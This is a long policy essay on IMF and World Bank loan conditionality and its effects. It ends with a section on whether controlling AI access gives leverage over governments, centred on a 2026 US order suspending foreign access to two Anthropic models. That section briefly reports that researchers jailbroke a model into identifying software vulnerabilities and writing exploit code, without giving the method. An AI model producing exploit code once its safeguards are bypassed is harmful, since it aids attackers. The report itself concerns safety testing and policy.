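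The World Bank introduced structural adjustment loans in 1980. The money went into a government's general budget, rather than to a project such as a dam or road, in return for changes to trade rules, prices, farm policy or state companies. The Bank's articles require loans to be for specific projects "except in special circumstances", and the Bank relied on that exception. By the 1999 financial year, just after the Asian crisis, adjustment loans made up more than half of its new lending. The Bank also worked closely with the IMF, so a country that borrowed from both could find the same reform in both sets of loan conditions.

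By the end of the 1980s, many reforms had disappointed, especially in Africa. A 1989 Bank report blamed a "crisis of governance" for many of the continent's difficulties. This raised the legal question of how far the Bank could deal with governance. In a December 1990 memorandum, Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel, concluded that it could do so where governance had a direct and obvious effect on the economy. Reform of the civil service, commercial law and the control of public money met this test. He also listed things the Bank still could not do, such as judging a country by its form of government, taking sides in party politics or steering a borrower towards a donor's political views.

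The Bank took up corruption by the same reasoning. James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president in 1995, later recalled that lawyers had warned him not to mention "the C-word" because corruption was political. He decided to treat it as an economic and social problem, and in 1996 he publicly promised to fight the "cancer of corruption". A later general counsel, Roberto Dañino, wrote in 2006 that the Bank could consider human rights where they had economic consequences.

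Shihata's test excluded some conditions, such as making loans depend on multiparty elections, which the Bank does not do. But the test is a weak filter, because most serious political events have an identifiable economic effect. The Bank once cited its ban on political considerations to justify lending to apartheid South Africa. The ban had not changed by August 2023, when the Bank stopped new public lending to Uganda over a law that imposed harsh penalties, including death in some cases, for homosexual acts. The Bank said that the law contradicted its values and that it needed to protect people from being excluded from its projects. Lending resumed in 2025, after the Bank had introduced extra safeguards.

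### More than 55,000 conditions

Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King made the most thorough count of IMF conditions. They searched 4,590 loan documents from 1985 to 2014 and found 55,465 conditions in 131 countries. Two researchers independently sorted the conditions by policy area and compared their results. The team could not obtain 58 documents, mostly from the most controversial loans, including South Korea's in 1997–99 and several of Argentina's.

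| Year | Programmes | Mean conditions | Median conditions | Most in one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 36 | 20.9 | 23 | Jamaica, 42 |
| 1990 | 50 | 26.7 | 25.5 | Pakistan, 61 |
| 1995 | 67 | 36.3 | 37 | Mauritania, 88 |
| 2000 | 64 | 40.8 | 42.5 | Kyrgyz Republic, 97 |
| 2004 | 57 | 43.5 | 47 | Romania, 126 |
| 2008 | 46 | 30.4 | 33 | Cameroon, 75 |
| 2011 | 50 | 31.6 | 32 | Haiti, 60 |
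| 2014 | 35 | 38.7 | 44 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, 92 |

The median IMF programme had about twice as many conditions in 2004 as in 1985. The median fell by about a third by 2011, then recovered most of that loss by 2014. Far fewer countries were borrowing in 2014 than in 2004, so the total number of conditions in force fell from about 2,500 to about 1,350 (estimated by multiplying the mean per programme by the number of programmes). The IMF can set conditions only for governments that need its money, and in most years it sets none for most countries.

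The count by policy area appears at first to show little expansion:

| Policy area | Conditions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt and arrears | 15,407 | 27.8% |
| Banks, money and the central bank | 13,948 | 25.1% |
| Budget and taxes | 13,756 | 24.8% |
| Trade, reserves and the exchange rate | 4,885 | 8.8% |
| State-owned companies | 3,303 | 6.0% |
| Wages, jobs and pensions | 1,987 | 3.6% |
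| Courts, business law, other institutions | 1,357 | 2.4% |
| Poverty reduction | 822 | 1.5% |

The researchers class the top four rows as core IMF policy areas, and these contain 86.5% of the conditions. However, the count reflects how often a condition applied in a year, so a debt ceiling tested every quarter weighs more than a law that parliament has to pass once, although the law may change the country far more. The core rows also include privatising state banks, cutting tariffs and introducing new taxes, which the IMF would once have left to governments.

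The share of programmes with at least one condition in a policy area is a better guide to the IMF's reach. In the mid- and late 1990s, 70% to 80% of programmes had a condition on state-owned companies. Labour conditions, mostly limits on public-sector pay, peaked in 2004, when more than 70% of programmes had one. Structural conditions of all kinds rose from very few in the mid-1980s to an average of about 16 per programme in 1998 and 1999.

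Critics called this mission creep, the growth of an organisation's activity beyond its original task. The numbers measure how much more the IMF asked for, but they don't identify who wanted it. Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge that some governments may have requested conditions themselves to overcome opposition at home. For example, a finance minister who already wants to close a loss-making railway could tell parliament that the IMF requires it.

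### The attempt to cut back

The IMF accepted part of the criticism. In 2000 it began to "streamline" its loan conditions, and in 2002 it adopted new guidelines based on five principles. Countries should own their programmes, meaning their governments should believe in the policies and take responsibility for them. Conditions should be few, clear and suited to the country, and the IMF should coordinate with other organisations. In 2008 it revised the guidelines and asked staff to justify each condition rigorously. The change to non-binding benchmarks followed in 2009.

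The early results were modest. In 2007 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office still found structural conditions "very detailed, not obviously critical, and often felt to be intrusive". The average number per programme fell from a peak of 16 to about 12 between 2001 and 2007. It dropped sharply in 2008, partly because the IMF was phasing out the binding type, then rose again. Asked about structural adjustment in 2014, Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, said "We don't do that any more." The average that year was 12.1, almost the same as before the 2008 drop.

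Kentikelenis and colleagues interpret the contrast as "escalating commitment to hypocrisy", in which an organisation answers each criticism with new language and token reforms while its practice stays much the same. Their data support a milder conclusion at least as well. Binding structural conditions gave way to benchmarks, and the peak of the late 1990s did not return. The IMF also changed its position on foreign capital flows, and the researchers found no condition in the last ten years of their data requiring a country to open itself to them.

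But some of the apparent restraint may have arisen because long-term borrowers had fewer state-owned companies left to sell. Countries that had borrowed from the IMF for 19 or more of the 30 years had a median of two conditions a year on such companies up to 2008 and none afterwards. Relative newcomers had a median of one after 2008.

The new social conditions were also weaker than the old budget ones. In sub-Saharan Africa, the researchers found results for 362 minimum-spending conditions, and governments had met only 184 of them. These conditions were almost always non-binding, so missing one did not necessarily delay a payment. The researchers then examined 18 cases with the worst records on social spending, each covering one country in one year. In 12 of them, the government had met every budget condition with a known result. Poor administration may explain part of the gap, but governments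 had good reason to prioritize the conditions that payments depended on.

### Why the charters did not prevent it

No amendment to either charter gave the IMF or the World Bank authority over privatisation, courts or pensions. Amending the IMF's Articles requires three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes, whereas the Board can adopt new guidelines on conditions by a simple majority. Reinterpreting the existing text was therefore much easier than changing it. In 1997 the IMF's management sought an amendment to give the IMF formal authority over members' controls on capital flows. Members abandoned the idea after the Asian crisis, but some loan programmes contained conditions on those controls anyway.

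Each organisation also interprets its own charter. If a member disputes an interpretation, the executive directors decide. The member can appeal to the governors, but they represent the same governments with much the same voting weights. No outside court reviews the result. The Forethought draft would similarly have its members vote on what "aggressive action" means, and a country accused of it would have no vote.

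Some of the key terms have no clear limit. The IMF says its broad definition of a balance-of-payments need has proved "sufficiently flexible" for lending in many situations. In 2022 it set up the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which lends for long-term problems, at first climate change and preparation for pandemics. The link to its mandate is that such problems could threaten a country's balance of payments in future, but so could an ageing population, a poor school system or a hostile neighbour.

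One economic problem can lead to another. A country may run out of dollars because its government borrows too much, and the government may borrow because the state electricity company loses money. The company may lose money because it charges too little and employs the friends of ministers. A lender that wants repayment has good reason to address each of these causes, which involves it in the work of one ministry after another. An allocating body that sold AI for cash would have no loan to protect, but concern about safety could involve it in national policy in a similar way. Whether a country can prevent the misuse of a powerful model depends on its police, its courts and the security of its data centres, and perhaps on unemployment among its programmers.

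Powerful members pushed to widen the IMF's loan conditions, and they can also push to narrow them. The United States promoted structural reform in the 1980s, but in April 2025 its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of mission creep for spending too much effort on climate change, gender and social issues. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) reports that most of the Board's directors still wanted to keep the climate work, while "a few" asked whether it had crowded out the IMF's core tasks. Powerful members may also want exceptions for friendly countries. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a brief from Boston University, reports softer conditions for countries aligned with the Western shareholders.

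Staff economists wrote their own ideas into loan programmes, including the belief that private ownership and open trade would end a crisis. Changes in economic thinking could also remove a condition, as they did with capital flows. Neither the staff nor the largest shareholders had to live under the resulting policies, so they had one less reason for restraint.

### Conditionality in 2026

The IMF's previous full review of conditions, the *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), led to a 2024 guidance note that moves further from economic neutrality. Under the note, staff may need to set "more granular" budget conditions, such as a minimum for public investment or a maximum for day-to-day spending. They must also record the depth of each structural reform, and the IMF wants these reforms to be deeper. The IMF working paper *Designing Expenditure Policy Conditionality in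 IMF-Supported Programs* (Hanedar and Munkacsi, 2025) draws on about 1,400 existing conditions in 105 programmes to give detailed advice on conditions for pensions, health, education, energy subsidies, social assistance and public-sector pay. Polak described choices in these areas as the government's responsibility.

The IMF's latest review of its lending conditions and programme design ended in September 2026. According to the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a presentation to civil society groups, it was to centre on 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, the outcome was that programmes should avoid excessive conditions and concentrate on measures essential to restoring stability. The IMF will test a medium-term strategy for choosing and sequencing reforms,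 limited to those directly linked to balance-of-payments problems. It will also assess programmes more systematically when they end. Most directors supported earlier budget cuts or tax rises where these were necessary and feasible, but several warned against making this a general rule, particularly for poor or conflict-affected countries.

Public argument over the review was more about the size and timing of cuts than the range of subjects. In *IMF-required austerity cuts quadrupled over past decade* (2026), Oxfam calculated that the median improvement in the budget balance required by the IMF rose from 0.21% of GDP a year in 2012–17 to 0.85% in 2018–25. Deficits grew much larger during the pandemic, so larger corrections do not by themselves prove that the IMF became stricter. After the decision, Oxfam accused the IMF of returning to shock therapy in *The IMF is "taking another step back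 towards the dark era"* (2026), but welcomed the Board's recognition that programmes should take account of who bears the costs.

More than 130 organisations had written to the Board ten days earlier. Eurodad's *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026) complained that the IMF had still not published substantive details of its proposals. The IMF (2026) had held a public consultation in the spring, which drew 83 responses. Some campaigners wanted more conditions. Transparency International's *2026 Review of IMF Program Design and Conditionality* (2026) called for "more ambitious and enforceable" measures against corruption. When different groups raise different issues with the IMF, such as pensions and bribery, it can easily end up setting conditions on all of them.

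Recent IMF lending to at least one country has carried many conditions. In *The lender that governs* (Dawn, 2026), a former IMF adviser counted 75 structural conditions and 30 standing commitments in Pakistan's programme after its third review in May. They cover energy, trade, investment, state companies and corruption. The programme was then about 20 months old, so it had added about 45 structural conditions a year, compared with an average of 12 per programme in 2014. The two counts may use different methods, and Pakistan has always been among the countries with the most conditions. It had 1,129 of all kinds between 1985 and 2014, more than any country except Romania.

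The new policy will reach borrowers gradually, through updated guidance and templates for the staff who negotiate programmes. In April 2026, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2026) also announced plans for a study of "Political Economy Considerations in IMF Work", a subject the IMF once tended to avoid on grounds of economic neutrality.

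## Who shaped the loan conditions, and what did they do to borrowing countries?

Researchers have studied for decades why some governments got easier loan terms than others and whether governments kept their promises. Counting the conditions does not settle either question. The evidence is firmer on who influenced the terms than on what the terms did.

### A seat on the Security Council

If the IMF's large shareholders used it to reward friendly governments, those governments would get easier loan terms. This is hard to test, because countries close to the United States may also trade more, owe less or run policies that IMF economists like, and any of these could explain why they face fewer conditions. A good test needs something that makes a country politically valuable for reasons unrelated to its economy.

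Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, used temporary membership of the United Nations Security Council to study how politics affects IMF loan conditions. The Council votes on sanctions and military action, so a country's vote matters to the IMF's main shareholders while it has a seat. Ten of the fifteen members serve two-year terms and then have to leave. Each region has a fixed number of these seats, and in Africa especially, countries take turns. A country's turn can come in a boom or a slump. Researchers can therefore compare a country's loan conditions while it has a seat with its conditions at other times.

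The rotation isn't fully random, since Brazil and Japan win seats often and about a fifth of the elections are contested. But a shortage of foreign currency is unlikely to decide when a country joins the Council, so the timing is close enough to random to be useful.

The study covered up to 314 IMF programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. A programme had about eight conditions in an average quarter. Countries that were on the Council, or had just won election to it, had about two and a half fewer, a reduction of roughly 30%. The simple averages, 8.3 and 6.6, differ by only a fifth. The 30% estimate comes from comparing each country with itself over time and adjusting for its debts, the size of its loan and the American aid it received. Programmes for Council members covered almost as many policy areas as other programmes, 9.3 on average compared with 10.2, and the difference could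 be due to chance.

Dreher and colleagues give Kenya as an example. Its programme of 1996–99 averaged two conditions a quarter, while its programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003 averaged between 3.75 and 5.25. Kenya sat on the UN Security Council in 1997 and 1998 and voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. But the programme began in March 1996, seven months before Kenya won its seat, so a reward for votes can't easily explain the terms set at the start. The statistical pattern across many countries is better evidence than this case.

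An earlier paper, *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008), found that Council members were also more likely to borrow. It used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004.

Counting conditions treats mild and severe ones alike. A 2017 World Bank loan to Serbia had only one condition, but it required at least twenty public tenders for companies held by the privatisation agency. A 2014 loan to Argentina had more than sixty, many of them too vague for the country to fail. Ray, Gallagher and Kring (2020), in *IMF Austerity Since the Global Financial Crisis*, measured severity directly, as the yearly improvement in the budget balance that the IMF required. Between 2008 and 2018, the IMF required smaller improvements from countries with more IMF votes and from those closely tied to Western Europe through exports and UN votes. These results agree with the Security Council study, but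 they are correlations and lack the timing that helped that study.

### Restarting a suspended loan

Favouritism can also affect a loan after a government has signed the agreement. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000 and distinguished the IMF's decision to suspend payments from its decision to resume them. Payments usually stop automatically when a government misses a binding target, but resuming them requires approval from the Executive Board, where the shareholders sit.

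The first decision followed economics fairly well. Programmes tended to stop when a central bank's reserves fell sharply, as the rules would suggest. The length of the suspension had little to do with the formal targets and a lot to do with a country's friends:

| Tie to a powerful shareholder | Stone's estimate of its effect on a suspension |
|---|---|
| American aid, highest in Africa compared with lowest | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 |
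| Membership of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees | Almost 17 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About 12 months shorter |
| UN votes closest to France's compared with furthest | At least 7 months shorter |

Some of these figures are very imprecise; the true effect of Commonwealth membership, for example, could be anything from two weeks to two years. Membership of a currency union might also have reassured the IMF about a country's policies, though Stone doubts that this explains the result. The size of a country's IMF quota made no difference, and neither did French or British aid, which suggests that American aid reflected American interest in a country rather than its general importance.

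Stone explains the pattern as a problem of commitment. The shareholders want the IMF to enforce its conditions in general, because otherwise nobody would take them seriously. But a shareholder that wants to keep an ally stable, or to launch a peacekeeping mission from the ally's territory, may not want the conditions enforced against that ally. Borrowers with powerful allies can foresee this, and they broke their conditions more often. The IMF therefore suspended their loan programs more often, but for shorter periods.

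A technical test for cutting a country off therefore gives limited protection from politics if readmission depends on a vote. Under Forethought's draft AI treaty, if a country broke the limit on training runs, how long it waited to buy access again might depend on who wanted it readmitted.

### What the World Bank's economists were writing about

Others besides shareholders also have influence. Cormier and Manger (2021), in *Power, ideas, and World Bank conditionality*, examined whether the Bank's loan conditions followed its own research. They had more than 13,000 conditions and almost 35,000 research papers from 1985 to 2014, too many to sort by hand, so they used a topic model. This statistical method finds words that often occur together and estimates how much of each text concerns each subject. The researchers supplied some keywords to define the subjects in advance.

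Shifts in the Bank's research and policy priorities explained the subjects of its loan conditions at least as well as the usual measures of donors' interests or borrowers' circumstances. This is evidence against the view that new priorities at the Bank are mostly rhetoric. But the finding only compares the importance of these factors, so shareholders may matter too. They appoint the Bank's leaders and may have influenced its priorities before those priorities affected any loans.

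The World Bank had promised to fit its loans to each country, but a government's conditions depended more on when it borrowed than on its particular problems. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (Cormier and Manger, 2020), an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, studied over 20,000 conditions in more than 1,000 loans. The year of a loan accounted for up to half of the variation in how much its conditions focused on each subject. Of the borrowing country's characteristics, only poverty made a substantial difference. Conditions on opening up trade and finance had largely disappeared by the early 2000s, while conditions on health, education and governance became more common.

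The studies of favouritism and of ideas are easier to reconcile than they look, because they measure different things. Politically favoured borrowers got fewer conditions and shorter suspensions, while ideas affected which subjects the conditions covered. The evidence on favouritism comes mainly from the IMF and the evidence on ideas from the World Bank, so this division may be less clear within either institution. Removing all favouritism would make lending fairer, but the lender's economists would still apply one view of good economic policy to dozens of countries at once.

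### Why a borrower's poor results prove little

Governments go to the IMF when they are in trouble. If their economies then do badly, the loan may be to blame, or the trouble may be. Economists call this the selection problem, and it can be written as a sum:

difference between borrowers and others = effect of the programme + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose borrowers grow by 1% a year and other countries by 4%, but the borrowers would have shrunk by 1% without the IMF. The programmes then raised growth by two percentage points, while the crisis lowered it by five. Comparing only the two groups' growth rates would make the programmes appear to have lowered growth by three points. Researchers cannot observe how borrowers would have fared without the IMF, so they have to estimate it.

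Comparing the years before and after an IMF loan can also make the loan's effect look better than it was. Governments often get their loans near the bottom of a crisis, when some recovery would have come anyway.

Researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened otherwise:

- Matching pairs each borrower with non-borrowers that had similar debts, reserves and growth. It can't allow for what the data leave out, such as a government's willingness to reform.
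- Instrumental variables use something that affects whether a country borrows but has no other route to its results. One instrument is the amount of money the IMF has available to lend, which changes for reasons outside any one borrower's control. If it affects growth in some other way, the estimate is wrong.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change in borrowers with the change in other countries over the same period. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.
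- A synthetic control is a weighted mixture of non-borrowers, chosen to track the borrower closely before the loan. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimate.

Researchers can also use political favouritism as an instrument, since a country's ties to large shareholders affect its chance of a loan. But countries that borrow because of such ties are also likely to get softer terms, so an estimate based on them may describe the effect of an unusually lenient programme.

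### Growth

The largest collection of results is by Balima and Sokolova, in *IMF programs and economic growth*, who gathered 994 estimates from 36 studies. The average was positive, but the estimates varied widely. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *IMF Programs and Growth*, sorted the same estimates by method, which shows how much depends on the choice. The averages are in percentage points of growth:

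| Method | Estimates | Studies | Average effect | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 285 | 6 | +0.89 | 80% |
| Difference-in-differences | 111 | 1 | +0.49 | 62% |
| Ordinary regression and others | 380 | 15 | +0.11 | 67% |
| Instrumental variables | 165 | 7 | +0.11 | 49% |
| Predicting borrowers' policies from their past behaviour | 50 | 6 | −0.21 | 36% |
| Before and after | 3 | 1 | −0.49 | 33% |

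The table also shows that one study supplied 111 of the 994 estimates. Those estimates share overlapping data and assumptions, so counting them as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. When Fernández Salguero treated all 994 as independent, one standard method gave an average effect of +0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.31. When he first combined the estimates within each study, assuming a moderate correlation between them, the average fell to +0.10 and the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.26, which includes zero.

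He also allowed for publication bias. Researchers may be more likely to publish an imprecise result if it is large, which inflates the average. One correction reduced the effect to +0.02.

The programmes may still have had an effect. The study-level results are precise enough to make an average effect above 0.3 points in either direction unlikely, but not to rule out one of 0.1 or 0.2. The five studies with the strongest designs found effects closer to zero, though five is a small number. The average could also be near zero because the programmes helped some countries and hurt others.

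Several sources are more favourable to IMF programmes. *Selection Bias and the Output Costs of IMF Programs* used four kinds of matching, none of which showed harm to growth, and found some evidence of a benefit. *Assessing the Growth Impact of IMF-Supported Programs*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports strong evidence of short-run growth gains compared with having no programme, especially where governments carried the programme out. The office is part of the IMF but independent of its management. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a 2026 brief drawing on 21 recent academic studies and the IMF's own research, concludes that programmes have become better at raising growth, although the IMF still underestimates the damage from budget cuts.

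The brief gives more weight to research published since 2015, whereas the pooled estimates include many older studies. IMF programmes may have improved, in which case an average over several decades would understate the effect of recent ones. The evidence is too weak to say whether borrowing from the IMF generally makes a country grow faster or more slowly.

### Poverty, health and public spending

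A programme can change who receives a country's output even if the total stays the same. *The effects of International Monetary Fund programs* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of social outcomes. Their results also conflict, but more of them point to harm.

Valentin Lang used the IMF's available money as an instrumental variable in 2016 and found that IMF programmes increased inequality, mainly because the poorest people lost income. Thomas Stubbs and colleagues found in 2021 that stricter budget targets were associated with more poverty and a larger share of income for the top tenth. However, Graham Bird and colleagues used matching in 2021 and found no significant rise in either poverty or inequality.

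Fernández Salguero attributes the disagreement to study quality, since most of the studies he rates as having a low risk of bias find harm. But his ratings depend partly on method, and he generally prefers instrumental variables to matching. In his later reanalysis of growth, he warns that the choice of method does not guarantee a valid result, because a poor instrument can mislead as badly as a poor match. That warning also applies to the studies of social outcomes. The 2026 Boston University brief also links programmes to more poverty and inequality, but it draws on much of the same literature, so it is not independent confirmation.

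Researchers who disagree about the IMF's effect on health spending may be answering different questions. Benedict Clements and colleagues found in 2013 that IMF programmes increased health and education spending in low-income countries, and a 2022 study of Ghana by Micheal Boachie and colleagues found no significant cut in health spending. *The impact of IMF conditionality on government health expenditure* (data published by Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2021) examines the effect of the number of binding conditions in 16 West African countries. It estimates that each additional binding condition lowered government health spending per head by about 0.25%, so twenty more would lower it by around 5%.

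Both findings could be true. A programme brings in money from the IMF and other lenders, which lets a government spend more than it otherwise could. Among countries with programmes, those with more conditions on wages and budgets may still spend less than those with fewer. In 2023, Alexander Kentikelenis and Stubbs similarly estimated that each additional structural condition reduced education spending.

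Claims about deaths need more caution. The 2025 review cites a study of post-communist countries in which IMF programmes were associated with a 16.6% rise in tuberculosis deaths. The study compared each country with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between countries as the cause, but not a crisis that arrived with the loan. The review also attributes to Elias Nosrati an estimate that programmes caused up to 90 extra deaths of children under five for every 1,000 live births. That is about the global death rate for young children from all causes in 1990, so it is very hard to believe as the effect of a loan programme. The association the brief reports between programmes and newborn deaths is a reason for concern, but the size of any effect remains uncertain.

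### Signing and carrying out

Loan conditions change a country only if its government carries them out, and governments often did not. In The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, Bernhard Reinsberg and Thomas Stubbs report that of 763 IMF programmes between 1980 and 2015, 512 (67%) were interrupted because governments failed to carry out the agreed policies. Of those, 291 never resumed. An IMF survey of the 1990s, cited by Stone, similarly found that 70% of programmes were interrupted at some point. Performance may have worsened since. Christian Aid, a charity that campaigns against austerity, says the IMF's 2018 review found falling completion rates.

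These figures don't mean that governments ignored two-thirds of their conditions, because one missed target can interrupt a programme in which a government has met thirty others. A programme can also be completed with waivers, or with most of its non-binding benchmarks unmet. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, governments met only about half of the minimum-spending conditions with known results.

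Reinsberg and Stubbs estimate that each extra condition makes an IMF programme at least 1.1% more likely to be interrupted, and a typical programme has 22 of the kind they counted. Conditions on privatisation, price controls and public sector reform were most closely linked to interruptions. However, the IMF might give more conditions to governments it already distrusts, which would make the conditions look more harmful than they are.

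*Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) attributes long lists of loan conditions to how the IMF works internally. The department responsible for a region drafts a programme, and then specialist departments add the conditions they care about without giving enough thought to what the country can manage. The list can therefore grow long without any shareholder asking for it. An AI allocation body with separate offices for security, competition and labour could end up with a long list in the same way.

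Low compliance makes it harder to judge how the conditions affected borrowing countries. If governments did not carry out the conditions, the conditions can't explain much of what followed, good or bad. Comparing governments that complied with those that didn't doesn't easily solve this problem, because a competent government may be better at both meeting the conditions and managing its economy.

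It also shows that the lender has the most power before it pays. The IMF can be sure of prior actions because a government must complete them before it receives the money. It can enforce later conditions only by stopping payments. A government whose crisis has passed may not mind that, and it can apply again if the crisis returns. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis) finds that countries routinely fail to carry out reforms and often come back for another loan.

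Loan conditions can still lead governments to adopt policies they would rather avoid. *Examining the Effect of IMF Conditionality on Natural Resource Policy* used data from 74 countries between 1980 and 2019 to study resource funds, which set aside income from oil or mining and so leave politicians less to spend. Countries with an IMF programme were more likely to create or regulate such a fund, particularly when the IMF could credibly threaten to suspend payments. Stone's results suggest that this threat is less credible against a country with powerful allies.

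### Influence without command

The strongest case for calling these lenders economic governors is their influence over policy. Researchers can link changes in resource funds and education budgets to the loan conditions, and prior actions let the IMF withhold a loan until a parliament has acted. This fits the claim that a body controlling something governments need can induce them to change policy. But the lenders are far from having the final say, since two-thirds of programmes break down and a borrower's allies can get its penalty shortened.

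A loan condition that requires a country to privatize a railway is an exercise of power over national policy, even if output stays the same. An average growth effect near zero therefore does not show that the IMF lacked influence, but it weakens the idea that the IMF determined how rich its borrowers became. The studies of inequality leave open the possibility that it had a larger role in determining who within those countries gained and lost.

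## Does control of AI access give more leverage than control of credit?

The IMF enforces most of its loan conditions by holding back the next instalment, and many governments have decided that they could manage without it. An allocating body would hold back the use of AI instead. A rough formula for what a country loses in either case is

loss = (v − o) × (T − S)

where v is the daily value of the supply to the country, o is the daily value of the best substitute, T is the length of the cut-off in days and S is the number of days that the country's stored supplies last. Suppose AI is worth $10 million a day to a small country and the supplier cuts it off for 90 days. With no substitute and nothing in store, the country loses $900 million. With a substitute worth $9 million a day, it loses $90 million. If it can also live off stored supplies for 30 days, it loses $60 million. Its government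 has an economic reason to give way only if the policy that the supplier wants would cost less than that.

A threat also works better if the supplier can see whether the customer has complied and can act at once if the customer hasn't. Until June 2026, there was little evidence on how any of this would work for AI. That month, the American government ordered a company to cut foreigners off from two of the world's most capable models, three days after their release.

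### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to repair their own systems. On 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

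Participation was voluntary, and the order specified that this section did not authorize a compulsory licence. It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It did not mention allied governments.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required it to suspend use of both models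 by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

Governments had long restricted exports of chips, but this was the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. He thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model over a network counts as an export. The model's parameters never leave the company's servers, and in January the House of Representatives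 had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. DW reported that officials also feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse such systems.

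Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every older and weaker model the company tested on the same task could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, anything the cut-off denied attackers was still available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which makes the government's side harder to check. The broader security case is stronger than the case for this particular order, because officials who wait until someone has used a model in a serious attack will act too late.

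The government lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations (about 100, according to Quartz (2026)). It withdrew the entire directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, classes the measure as an export ban that was in force for 18 days.

### A voluntary system with a list

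On the day of the partial approval, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers at the government's request, as AP (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, a day after reports that the administration had approved the wider release.

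The next reports concerned who chooses the customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, relays a CNBC story of 17 July in which two people familiar with the matter described a programme named Gold Eagle. Under it, the government would replace the developers in approving the partners who receive new models first. In a statement quoted by Quartz, a White House official replied that the administration does not approve private releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, since a company can be free to refuse a request and still agree to it because it has just seen what happened to a competitor.

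*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument at length. The Center concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, but it objects to the lack of a statute, published criteria or court review. It imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the other. The executive order does little to address that worry, since it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

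*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a similar objection. RUSI accepts that tiered access can be sensible but asks who decides which organisations belong in which tier, whether the criteria are public, and how anyone left out can appeal. It contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in law.

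The administration finished its framework for reviewing AI models by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is private but not classified. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on 4 August to review the draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

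The framework was still private on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both pieces give one critic's view. But the question about foreign governments matters in practice, because a ministry in Ottawa or Nairobi that wanted to build a service on an American model could not look up the rule that might exclude it.

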